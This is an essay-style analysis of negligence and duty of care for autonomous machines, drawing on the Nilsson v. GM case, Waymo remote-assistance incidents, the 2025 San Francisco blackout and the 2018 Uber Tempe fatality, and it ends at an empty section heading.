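# Should machines owe a duty of care for human safety when no one is continuously supervising them?

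## What a duty of care is, and three ways a machine could be held to one

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people whom one's conduct may foreseeably injure. Drivers owe it to other people on the road, and manufacturers owe it to the people who use their products. Judges developed the idea for people and companies. Engineers now build machines, such as driverless cars, delivery robots and software agents, that can work for long stretches on their own and bring in a person only when necessary. People disagree about whether such a machine should have to be as careful as a person doing the same job, but they are often answering different questions, because "the machine owes a duty of care" can mean at least three things. A low-speed collision in San Francisco shows how easily these meanings are confused.

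### Nilsson v. General Motors

On 7 December 2017, a Chevrolet Bolt belonging to Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was driving itself at twelve miles an hour in the centre lane of Oak Street, a one-way street with three lanes. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take control if necessary. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) uses the reports on the crash to reconstruct what happened next. The Bolt began to merge into a gap on its left. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, was coming up behind at about seventeen miles an hour, riding between the centre and right lanes (lane splitting, which California allows). He accelerated into the space the Bolt was leaving. Then a minivan ahead slowed down, the gap began to close, and the Bolt returned to the centre lane and sideswiped him. Nilsson fell and hurt his neck and shoulder. The safety driver tried to steer away but failed,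 according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020).

Nilsson said the car had veered suddenly back into his lane. According to Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms*, GM told the California Department of Motor Vehicles that the Bolt had moved back because the gap had become too small, and that the motorcyclist "wobbled and fell over" while splitting lanes. The police blamed only Nilsson, for overtaking on the right when it was unsafe.

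Nilsson sued GM in a federal court in January 2018. His lawyers pleaded that GM owed other road users a duty of care to have its car "operate in a manner in which it obeys the traffic laws and regulations", and that GM had breached this duty because the car "drove in such a negligent manner that it veered into an adjacent lane". Casey calls this a watershed, probably the first time anyone had accused a robot of negligence in an American court filing. Almost all legal scholars had expected people in Nilsson's position to sue over a defective product instead.

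The pleading is more conventional than that description suggests, because GM both owes the duty and breaches it, and only the bad driving is attributed to the car. Casey acknowledges in his footnotes that the company remained the responsible party, and he opens his article with an American appeal judge's remark from 1984 that "robots cannot be sued". They lack legal personality, which is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties.

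No court ruled on any of this, so the case sets no precedent. The parties gave notice of a settlement on 30 May 2018. On 26 June, according to IADC's *Ethics and Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of notes from an association of defence lawyers, the court entered their agreement to dismiss the case with prejudice, which means that Nilsson cannot bring the claim again. The terms are secret. GM admitted no fault on the part of the Bolt, according to Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018), and said both sides wanted to resolve the matter, according to BBC's *GM settles self-driving legal action with California biker*. Given the police report, Marchant and Bazzi think it unlikely that a lawyer would have taken the case if a person had been driving the Bolt. They wonder whether GM feared bad publicity or a jury's reaction to an unfamiliar technology. The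 case is still useful because its facts are simple and because Nilsson pleaded that the car itself drove carelessly, which is a human kind of fault.

### The elements of negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by breaching a duty of care. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind for which courts award compensation.

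A famous source of the general duty is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which the House of Lords decided in 1932. May Donoghue drank ginger beer that a friend had bought for her in a café, and said she had found the remains of a snail in the bottle. She had no contract with the manufacturer, so on the older view she had little hope of a claim against him. The Lords held, by three to two, that he could still owe her a duty. Lord Atkin said that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts and omissions that they can foresee would be likely to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone whom their conduct affects so closely and directly that they ought to have that person in mind. American lawyers usually cite section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, which is not a statute but which courts often follow. *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous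 Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) quotes its rule that an actor ordinarily has to exercise reasonable care "when the actor's conduct creates a risk of physical harm".

Both formulas assume that someone is acting. That usually causes no trouble, and Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, observes that defendants seldom contest the duty element. On Oak Street, someone plainly owed Nilsson a duty not to drive into him, but it is harder to say who. If a person had been driving, that person would have owed the duty. Because software was driving, the candidates are the car, the safety driver and GM, and Nilsson's lawyers chose GM.

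Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is normally the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Swinging back into a lane that a motorcycle had just entered may or may not have been careless. A careful driver might have checked first, or braked and waited half in and half out of the lane, but a careful driver with a minivan slowing ahead might also have done what the Bolt did. Choi explains that breaking a safety statute, such as a traffic law, can count as proof of carelessness in itself, which may be why Nilsson's lawyers framed the duty in terms of obeying traffic laws. That approach was difficult for them because the only violation in the police report was Nilsson's own.

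To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable. The first part looks easy, because Nilsson would probably have stayed upright if the Bolt had not come back. He would also have stayed upright if he had not moved up into the gap, but California juries can divide fault between the parties, so his own carelessness would not have ended the claim. As for foreseeability, lane splitting is common in California, and anyone who puts a car on a San Francisco street can expect motorcycles beside it.

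Foreseeability is harder to establish when a machine surprises its makers. Smart and colleagues, two roboticists and a lawyer, see this as the main problem that autonomous systems pose for any law based on fault, because it is hard to say how builders could be at fault for behaviour they could not reasonably have anticipated. Choi is unpersuaded by the defence that the software was an independent actor that broke the causal chain between the developer and the injury. In his view, a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls has probably done enough to be liable, so long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it happened was not. That seems right for a car that hits a motorcycle, but less clearly right for a general-purpose system whose possible harms nobody can list.

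Damage is the simplest element in this case. Nilsson was physically injured and, by his account, had to take disability leave from work. If he had wobbled and regained his balance unhurt, he would have had no claim in negligence, however badly the Bolt had driven.

### Care beforehand, blame and payment afterwards

That last point separates the obligation to be careful from blame and compensation, which the phrase "duty of care" tends to blur together. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has failed to take care. The police may fine her, but nobody can sue her for negligence. The obligation applies before anything goes wrong and is meant to guide conduct. Blame and compensation come afterwards, if at all, and either can come without the other. The settlement with Nilsson, for example, closed his claim for compensation without anyone accepting blame.

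The law has several routes to payment besides ordinary negligence:

- Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless.
- Vicarious liability is the liability of one person, typically an employer, for a wrong that another commits. If Nilsson had sued the safety driver for careless driving, Casey expects that the claim would have ended up with the company by this route.
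- Product liability is the liability of those who make or sell a product for harm that a defect in it causes, whether the defect lies in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. It began as a form of strict liability, but Choi points out that judges now decide most of it by asking what was reasonable, much as they do in negligence.

Whether a machine should owe a duty of care is first a question about how it should behave, and deciding who pays for accidents does not settle it. Someone could support strict liability because they want victims of driverless cars to be compensated every time, yet have no view at all on how carefully the cars should drive. Another person could care a great deal about how the cars drive and think insurance should cover the costs.

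A person can also breach a moral duty without breaching a legal one, or the reverse. Some courts have held that a passer-by has no legal duty to rescue a stranger, but most people would still think badly of someone who watched a child drown in shallow water. Choi notes that courts hold newly licensed teenagers to the same standard as professional racing drivers. A seventeen-year-old who does her best and still hits a cyclist may have breached her legal duty without deserving much blame. Legislators and judges set such standards for practical reasons, and they could set one for machines without first deciding whether a machine can do wrong.

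### Three claims about the machine

With those distinctions in hand, "machines should owe a duty of care" divides into three claims.

A *literal duty* is one the machine itself owes. On this view, the Bolt was obliged to look out for Nilsson, and if it drove carelessly, it wronged him. GM could also be liable, just as an employer may be liable alongside an employee who breaches her own duty by driving a van carelessly, but the primary wrongdoer on Oak Street would be the car. Making this the law would require a large change, since nobody can currently sue a robot as they would sue a person, and a car has no money to pay damages. The moral claim needs no legislation, only an argument that a machine is the kind of thing that can owe something to somebody.

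The *attributed duty* is the claim that the machine's conduct should be judged as if it owed the duty, with a person or company answering for any breach. On this view the Bolt itself owes nothing, but a court would compare its driving with that of a careful driver in the same traffic and make GM pay if it fell short. The wording of Nilsson's complaint comes close to this view. So does Casey, who argues that fault can be shown without finding the faulty line of code. Self-driving cars keep detailed logs of what they sense and do, from which investigators can infer whether the driving was careless. He counts more than eighty reported collisions in California involving fully automated driving, and says that ordinary reasoning about fault was adequate for all of them. The arrangement resembles vicarious liability, with the awkward difference that an employee really commits the wrong for which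 the employer answers, whereas the machine's wrong is a useful fiction.

The *human duty* is the claim that only the people and companies behind the machine owe the duty, which they meet by how they build, deploy and watch it. Nilsson's lawyer took a similar line outside court when he said that GM was "100% responsible", in Popular Science's *A Motorcyclist is Suing GM After Crashing into its Self-driving Car* (2018). GM could also be responsible under the attributed duty, but under the human duty a court would look for carelessness in the decisions of people at GM and Cruise. It might ask whether anyone tested what the car does when it abandons a lane change and a motorcycle has already filled the space behind it. Smart and colleagues argue that the makers of a robot cannot fully control what it will do, but can control how much they test it and how clearly they explain its limits to one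 another and to its users, so it is fair to fault them for a missing test or warning. Choi favours negligence law for much the same reason, objecting that rules aimed at the technology let the engineers who made it distance themselves from the harm.

The attributed duty and the human duty can lead to opposite results for the same collision. Suppose that no careful driver would have swung back as the Bolt did, but that GM's engineers had tested abandoned lane changes thoroughly, including with motorcycles, and could not reasonably have discovered the fault. Nilsson wins under the attributed duty because the driving was bad, but loses under the human duty because nobody was careless. Now suppose that any human driver would have missed the motorcycle in a blind spot, but that the Bolt's sensors could have detected it and the engineers had neglected to make the software use them. If the standard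 is a careful human driver, the car drove well enough, so Nilsson has no claim under the attributed duty but a good one under the human duty. Marchant and Bazzi expect arguments of this second kind in almost every crash, because automated cars can avoid collisions that people cannot. The result depends on which standard is used, and that is disputed.

So a person can consistently answer the headline question both yes and no. A judge might think it absurd that a car could owe anyone a duty, but still want to measure its driving against a careful driver's. A philosopher might accept that some future machine could owe duties but deny that any present one does, which leaves today's obligations with the manufacturers. An engineer might reject the first two claims and still think she owes a demanding duty to the people her machine will meet.

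A safety driver was supervising the Bolt from the driver's seat and reached for the wheel. Without that driver, the literal and attributed duties would stay the same, because the same swerve in the same traffic would be just as careful or careless. The human duty would grow, because GM would also have to justify its decision to leave the car unwatched.

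## Working without continuous supervision: what calling on humans as needed requires

Thousands of driverless cars on American roads already operate without anyone watching each one continuously. When a car's software requests help, staff in a distant office respond. Companies usually cite this ability to call for help as part of their justification for leaving a car unwatched. Whether the arrangement is careful enough depends on details that companies seldom publish, such as how often the cars call and how many people are available to answer.

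### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the extent to which a machine selects and carries out actions without a human deciding or approving them. Engineers treat it as a matter of degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a scale of ten levels, which Sheridan had first drawn up with a colleague in the 1970s:

1. The machine gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
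2. The machine offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for that.
10. It does everything and ignores the person.

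A machine can have different levels of automation for different parts of its work. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A collision alarm in a cockpit, for example, gathers and analyses information by itself, but the pilot still flies the aircraft.

Carmakers and regulators mostly use another scale, from the engineering body SAE International. It runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 it drives itself in certain conditions, but someone in the driver's seat must take over when it asks. A Level 4 car also drives itself only in certain conditions (its operational design domain), but nobody has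 to take over. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a notice from the US accident investigation board, such a car should manage failures and come to a safe stop by itself. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest robotaxi fleet in this section, describes its cars as Level 4, which is a claim about their design and gives little indication of how often they need advice.

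Kinds of supervision differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If someone has to approve each action (level 5 of the ten), the machine waits. If someone can only veto (level 6), the machine goes ahead, though the person has had a chance to object. Under supervision as needed, which is closest to level 9, the person may never learn that there was anything to decide. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff help only if a truck requests it, and compared them to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. A person on call can catch only the mistakes that the software flags, while a person who approves every action has some chance of catching any mistake.

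### Four conditions

Suppose that an unwatched machine is about to cause harm that a person could prevent. The person on call can do nothing unless the machine's software registers that something is wrong. Even then, a request is no use if it goes out so late that the harm comes before the reply. A prompt request is no use if everyone on duty is busy, or if the person who picks it up gives a bad answer. The machine is also still somewhere while it waits, perhaps in a traffic lane, and must not become a danger there. So supervision as needed rests on four conditions:

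- the machine recognises that it needs help;
- it asks in time;
- a competent person is free;
- it stays safe while it waits.

A machine can make up for a slow or missing reply by staying safe while it waits. If a truck can always pull off the road and stop (engineers call such a stable state a minimal risk condition), the lack of a reply only delays it. Aurora has made it a safety requirement that a truck be no less safe if no one answers, for whatever reason. But the ability to stop safely does not help when the software misses a problem, because nothing triggers the stop, or when someone replies promptly but gives the wrong answer.

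### Mistakes that trigger no request

Recognising the need for help is the hardest condition to meet, because the software that makes a mistake is often the software that has to notice it. School buses are a good test of this. American drivers generally have to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one. Waymo found a software issue that could make its cars slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now did better than human drivers. The formal recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles.

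If a car's software classifies driving on as correct, it won't send a request, so staff can't correct it if it is wrong. Suppose a fleet misreads 100 school buses in a year, the software flags 60 of those cases as uncertain and sends them to staff, and staff answer 90% of the requests correctly. They would prevent 54 mistakes, and 46 would get through. Even if the staff never erred, 40 would still get through because the software wouldn't have sent requests for them.

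A company can have its cars ask staff for help more readily. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says its cars contact staff in ambiguous situations even when the software could confidently proceed. This catches some errors, but not those where the software finds nothing ambiguous, and it gives staff more requests to answer. The remaining errors have to be discovered in some other way. In Atlanta, the regulator learned of the problem from a media report. In Austin, Texas, the school district reported a series of incidents, at least one of which a bus's cameras had recorded. Both methods depend on someone outside the company noticing the error, and work only after the car has gone past.

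### Too little time to ask

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported by the Santa Monica Daily Press, the child got out of a queued vehicle and crossed quickly in front of it. The Waymo, travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb. Her injuries were minor, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). A remote worker in Michigan contacted the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

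That worker could not have prevented the collision. At 17 miles an hour a car covers about 7.6 metres a second, so it would travel 38 metres before a reply that took five seconds arrived. A request is useful only if there is enough time before the harm for transmission, the wait for a free person, that person to understand the scene and reply, and the car to act. When there is less time than that, the machine has to respond alone. Waymo accepts this in its reply, saying that its requests are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. A company therefore cannot excuse poor emergency driving by pointing to the staff on call.

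Much of the political argument has been about transmission time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, puts the companies' average one-way delays at 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad, and the office cites the longer delay as a reason not to use workers overseas. This objection seems weak when staff are giving advice, because Waymo says the average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds", and an extra tenth of a second adds little to that.

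Delay is a greater concern when a remote worker actually drives the car. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla lets its staff take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

### A wrong answer in Austin

In another school bus case, the car did request human help. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency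 has not yet determined the probable cause.

The car had detected that it needed help, asked in time and waited safely, but the person gave the wrong answer. All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office thinks this incident casts doubt on that. The assurance may still be accurate for the kind of advice the companies mostly describe, such as a suggested path, which Motional says its car will not follow if it detects an object in the way. The worker in Novi, however, was answering a question. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, the worker was helping to analyse information, and the car then chose and carried out the action. The software had asked because it could not settle the question, so it was poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer. The companies like to describe the role as "advice, not control", which understates how much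 a one-word answer can decide.

Markey's office also asks whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection caused the mistake. Waymo's overseas staff, about half the total, need only a Philippine licence. This worker was in Michigan, so the case is poor evidence against using overseas staff, but it shows that domestic staff make mistakes too, and a company that relies on them has to plan for that.

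### How many people it takes

Competent people also have to be available. If each vehicle in a fleet of 300 requests help once every two hours on average, and each request takes two minutes to handle, the fleet sends 150 requests an hour. These take 300 minutes of work, so five people are busy on average.

Five people on duty would not be enough. Requests arrive unevenly, and people with no slack never catch up after a busy spell, so the queue would tend to grow without limit. To work out how many more to hire, planners can use the Erlang C formula, which comes from the study of telephone exchanges. If *a* is the average number of busy people and *n* the number on duty, the chance that a request has to wait is

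T / (S + T), where T = (aⁿ / n!) × n / (n − a) and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!

With *a* = 5 and *n* = 8, T is about 25.8 and S about 128.6, so about 17% of requests have to wait. Their average wait is two minutes divided by (8 − 5), or 40 seconds. With only six people on duty, about 59% of requests would wait, for two minutes on average. A company could reasonably call eight people for 300 vehicles careful staffing for an ordinary day.

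The formula assumes that vehicles run into trouble independently of one another. If something makes 100 of them request help at once, eight people who together handle four requests a minute need about 25 minutes to respond to them all, even if no other vehicle requests help. If the other 200 vehicles keep sending their usual requests, it takes more than 40 minutes. Doubling the staff would cut the 25 minutes to about 12, which is still a long time for a vehicle to be stopped at a junction, and the extra staff would have almost nothing to do on other days.

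It is hard to say how real fleets compare. In their letters, Aurora and the other six companies gave this information about what remote staff may do, where they work and what happens if the connection fails or nobody answers:

| Company | Powers of remote staff | Location | If help does not come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information and advice only | Texas, Pennsylvania | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
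| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | No details |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths | Nevada | Car moves to or holds a safe position and stops |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input | United States | Car comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advice, changes of path, short nudges; direct driving up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas, California | No details |
| Waymo | Advice; can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, a tool so far used only in training | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Car looks for a place to pull over |
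| Zoox | Guidance, suggested paths | United States | Car can pull over by itself |

Waymo, the only company to give the size of its staff, has about 70 people on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Waymo treats this ratio as confidential in its letter to Markey, although the letter contains both numbers. The ratio is close to the one for every 37.5 in the example, but it means little without knowing how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. If each request took two minutes, 70 people could keep up only if each car requested help less than about once every 86 minutes. If each took thirty seconds, the cars could request help four times as often. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen and that its software resolves most of them before anyone answers. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles made up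 about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo describes what followed in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

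The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages. Waymo told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

This is the problem of the 100 simultaneous requests on a larger scale. By Waymo's account, the cars could handle a dark signal, and a single car that hesitated would have had its answer within seconds. The trouble arose because a single cause made a large part of the fleet hesitate at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that it was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. That distinction matters for the duty of care because it points to what people at Waymo decided about how many confirmation checks to require and how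 many staff to have ready for them.

The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though Waymo does not mention this in its account. A disaster can therefore increase the number of requests and also cut the cars off from the people who answer them. Waymo runs four centres so that one can take over another's work, but this does not help when the network fails where the cars are.

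Waiting safely for human help proved harder than the case of a single car suggests. A stopped car usually endangers nobody, but it may if it is in front of a fire engine. Hundreds of stopped cars can close a street, even if each stop would be reasonable alone. Stanford CIS points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and observes that clearing them might mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

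People in the city also needed to reach Waymo, but its emergency hotline failed at the same time as everything else. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A working hotline is one of the few protections when a machine's software has not detected a problem, because a firefighter can still see that a car is in the way and report it.

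Waymo has since started giving its cars more information about outages so that they cross dark signals "more decisively". This will shorten the next queue, but people will also check fewer of the software's decisions. That is probably a good trade for dark signals, given how many the cars crossed. It would be harder to defend for school buses, which the cars have handled wrongly. A company has to choose how readily its machines call for help with each kind of problem, and then employ enough people to answer.

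Few outside rules govern that choice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance. After the power cut, the engineer Missy Cummings argued that regulators should step in, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Markey's office has announced a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, transmission delays and reporting. Reporting would probably be the most useful part, because nobody can judge whether a company has enough staff without knowing how many requests for help its machines send.

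### Murphy and Woods on who must see to it

Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies the safety of automation, discussed many of these problems in their 2009 article "Beyond Asimov". They criticised the three laws Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots: a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself, with the earlier laws taking priority. Murphy and Woods objected that these laws make the robot responsible for safety, when robots could not reliably recognise people and were legally treated as products. The objection about perception is weaker now that cars can find their way through crowded streets. The one about responsibility has held up better, since nobody in San Francisco made the cars answer for the blocked streets.

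"Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics" proposes three replacements for Asimov's laws. The first is that a human may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people who work with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second is that a robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles. The third is that a robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can also hand over control smoothly.

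According to Ohio State News, these laws put the responsibility back on humans, which makes them an early version of the human duty. They also cover more than the machine, so a company with an excellent car but too few people on call still falls short of the first law. The second law would give a firefighter's request to move a car more weight than a passer-by's. In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), a post on the website of her rescue robotics centre, CRASAR, Murphy wrote that rescue robots have humans behind them and in front of them. So do robotaxis, although the people in front of them never agreed to take part.

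More autonomy does not remove the need to plan for people, because any transfer of control to them must be smooth. Murphy and Woods compare a robot that depends on a distant operator for its reflexes to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck. They therefore want machines to handle urgent dangers alone, but they also want designers to identify in advance when control should pass to someone else and to build the means of passing it. The person taking over may have been doing something else a moment before and needs time to understand the situation. Murphy and Woods argue that although designers cannot foresee every disturbance, designers can be nearly certain there will be some, so calling an event unpredictable does not excuse them. Waymo, for example, could not have known when a citywide power cut would happen, but cities do lose power, and its checks had already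 worked during smaller outages.

*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that Murphy and Woods's laws, like Asimov's, assume that a robot can make moral decisions. The second and third laws do suggest this, since both begin with what "a robot must" do, but they can also be read as instructions to designers. A designer can make a car give an ambulance crew's request priority over its passenger's without the car understanding why ambulances matter, just as a lift designer can give firefighters a key that overrides the buttons.

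Murphy has also observed that robots in the field always fall short of the autonomy their designers intended, leaving too few ways to coordinate them with people. Designers make little provision for human help because they expect the robots to need little. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as the company expands to 15 US cities. Waymo told Markey that it expects requests per mile to keep falling and will adjust its staffing accordingly. If Murphy is right, Waymo should cut staff only after that rate has fallen, and should measure it in the newest cities, where the cars are most likely to need help.

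## What can be expected of the person on call

Having enough people on duty does not help if they cannot do what the company expects of them. The best-documented example is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the first death involving an automated test vehicle. An operator sat in the driver's seat the whole time, and such continuous supervision should in principle be safer than supervision only when needed.

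### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, a Volvo belonging to Uber's self-driving division was driving itself along North Mill Avenue at about 44 miles an hour. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigators' final report, lists how the software classified Herzberg as the car approached:

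| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
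| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving; partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's sensors picked up the pedestrian from about 107 metres away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected her steady movement across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

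The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. (The investigators' preliminary report, covered by Fortune (2018), gave 1.3 seconds.) It did not brake then, because the engineers had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The delay was meant to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The operator got no signal that it had begun. By the time it ended, the hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard just to lessen the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

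The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. In the preliminary report, Uber explained that this would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". According to the final report, Uber disabled it because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

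Vasquez looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. A television show had been streaming to her account for the whole trip, and for 34% of the time the car was moving, she had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her lawyers later disputed part of this, saying that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Either way, she wasn't watching the road. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid her or at least soften the impact.

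### What happened to Vasquez and to Uber

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told him that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was only a matter of time.

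Uber faced no criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), replied in a short letter that she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but did not explain why. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article for the online digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Htin contrasts the charge against Vasquez with the civil settlement that Uber reached with Herzberg's family.

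The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Until about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's few checks caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

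Those 18 cases would have been strong evidence in a negligence claim, because Uber would have struggled to argue that it could not have foreseen a distracted operator. Because of the settlement, no jury had to decide whether Uber was negligent.

### Why the failure was predictable

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the problem 35 years earlier. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article mostly about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that could not be automated, including watching for the automation to fail. She cited attention research that had found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes, on a loop she had completed 73 times with the software driving.

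Operators also have to take control when the automation fails. People who rarely do a job by hand lose the skill, and someone who has not been controlling a process lacks the up-to-date understanding that controlling it gives. Yet operators usually have to take over when something out of the ordinary has happened and the job is harder than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

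Later research supports her. The NTSB reviewed it and concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. So a company that improves its software also makes its operators less likely to catch the remaining mistakes, unless it keeps them alert. Carmakers had evidence of this before Tempe. The Eno Center for Transportation (2017) reported that Ford's engineers routinely fell asleep while testing automated cars, and that alarms did not keep them awake.

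People who are paying attention can also trust a machine too much. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, but every participant still followed it instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. Remote staff may also be vulnerable to this, since they usually see a situation only after a car's software has turned it into a question.

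Under supervision as needed, nobody expects the person on call to watch for hours, which was the impossible part of Vasquez's job. But taking over is harder, because that person starts with no idea of what has been happening. Whether this arrangement is better depends on how much time the machine gives them to take over.

### How long a takeover takes

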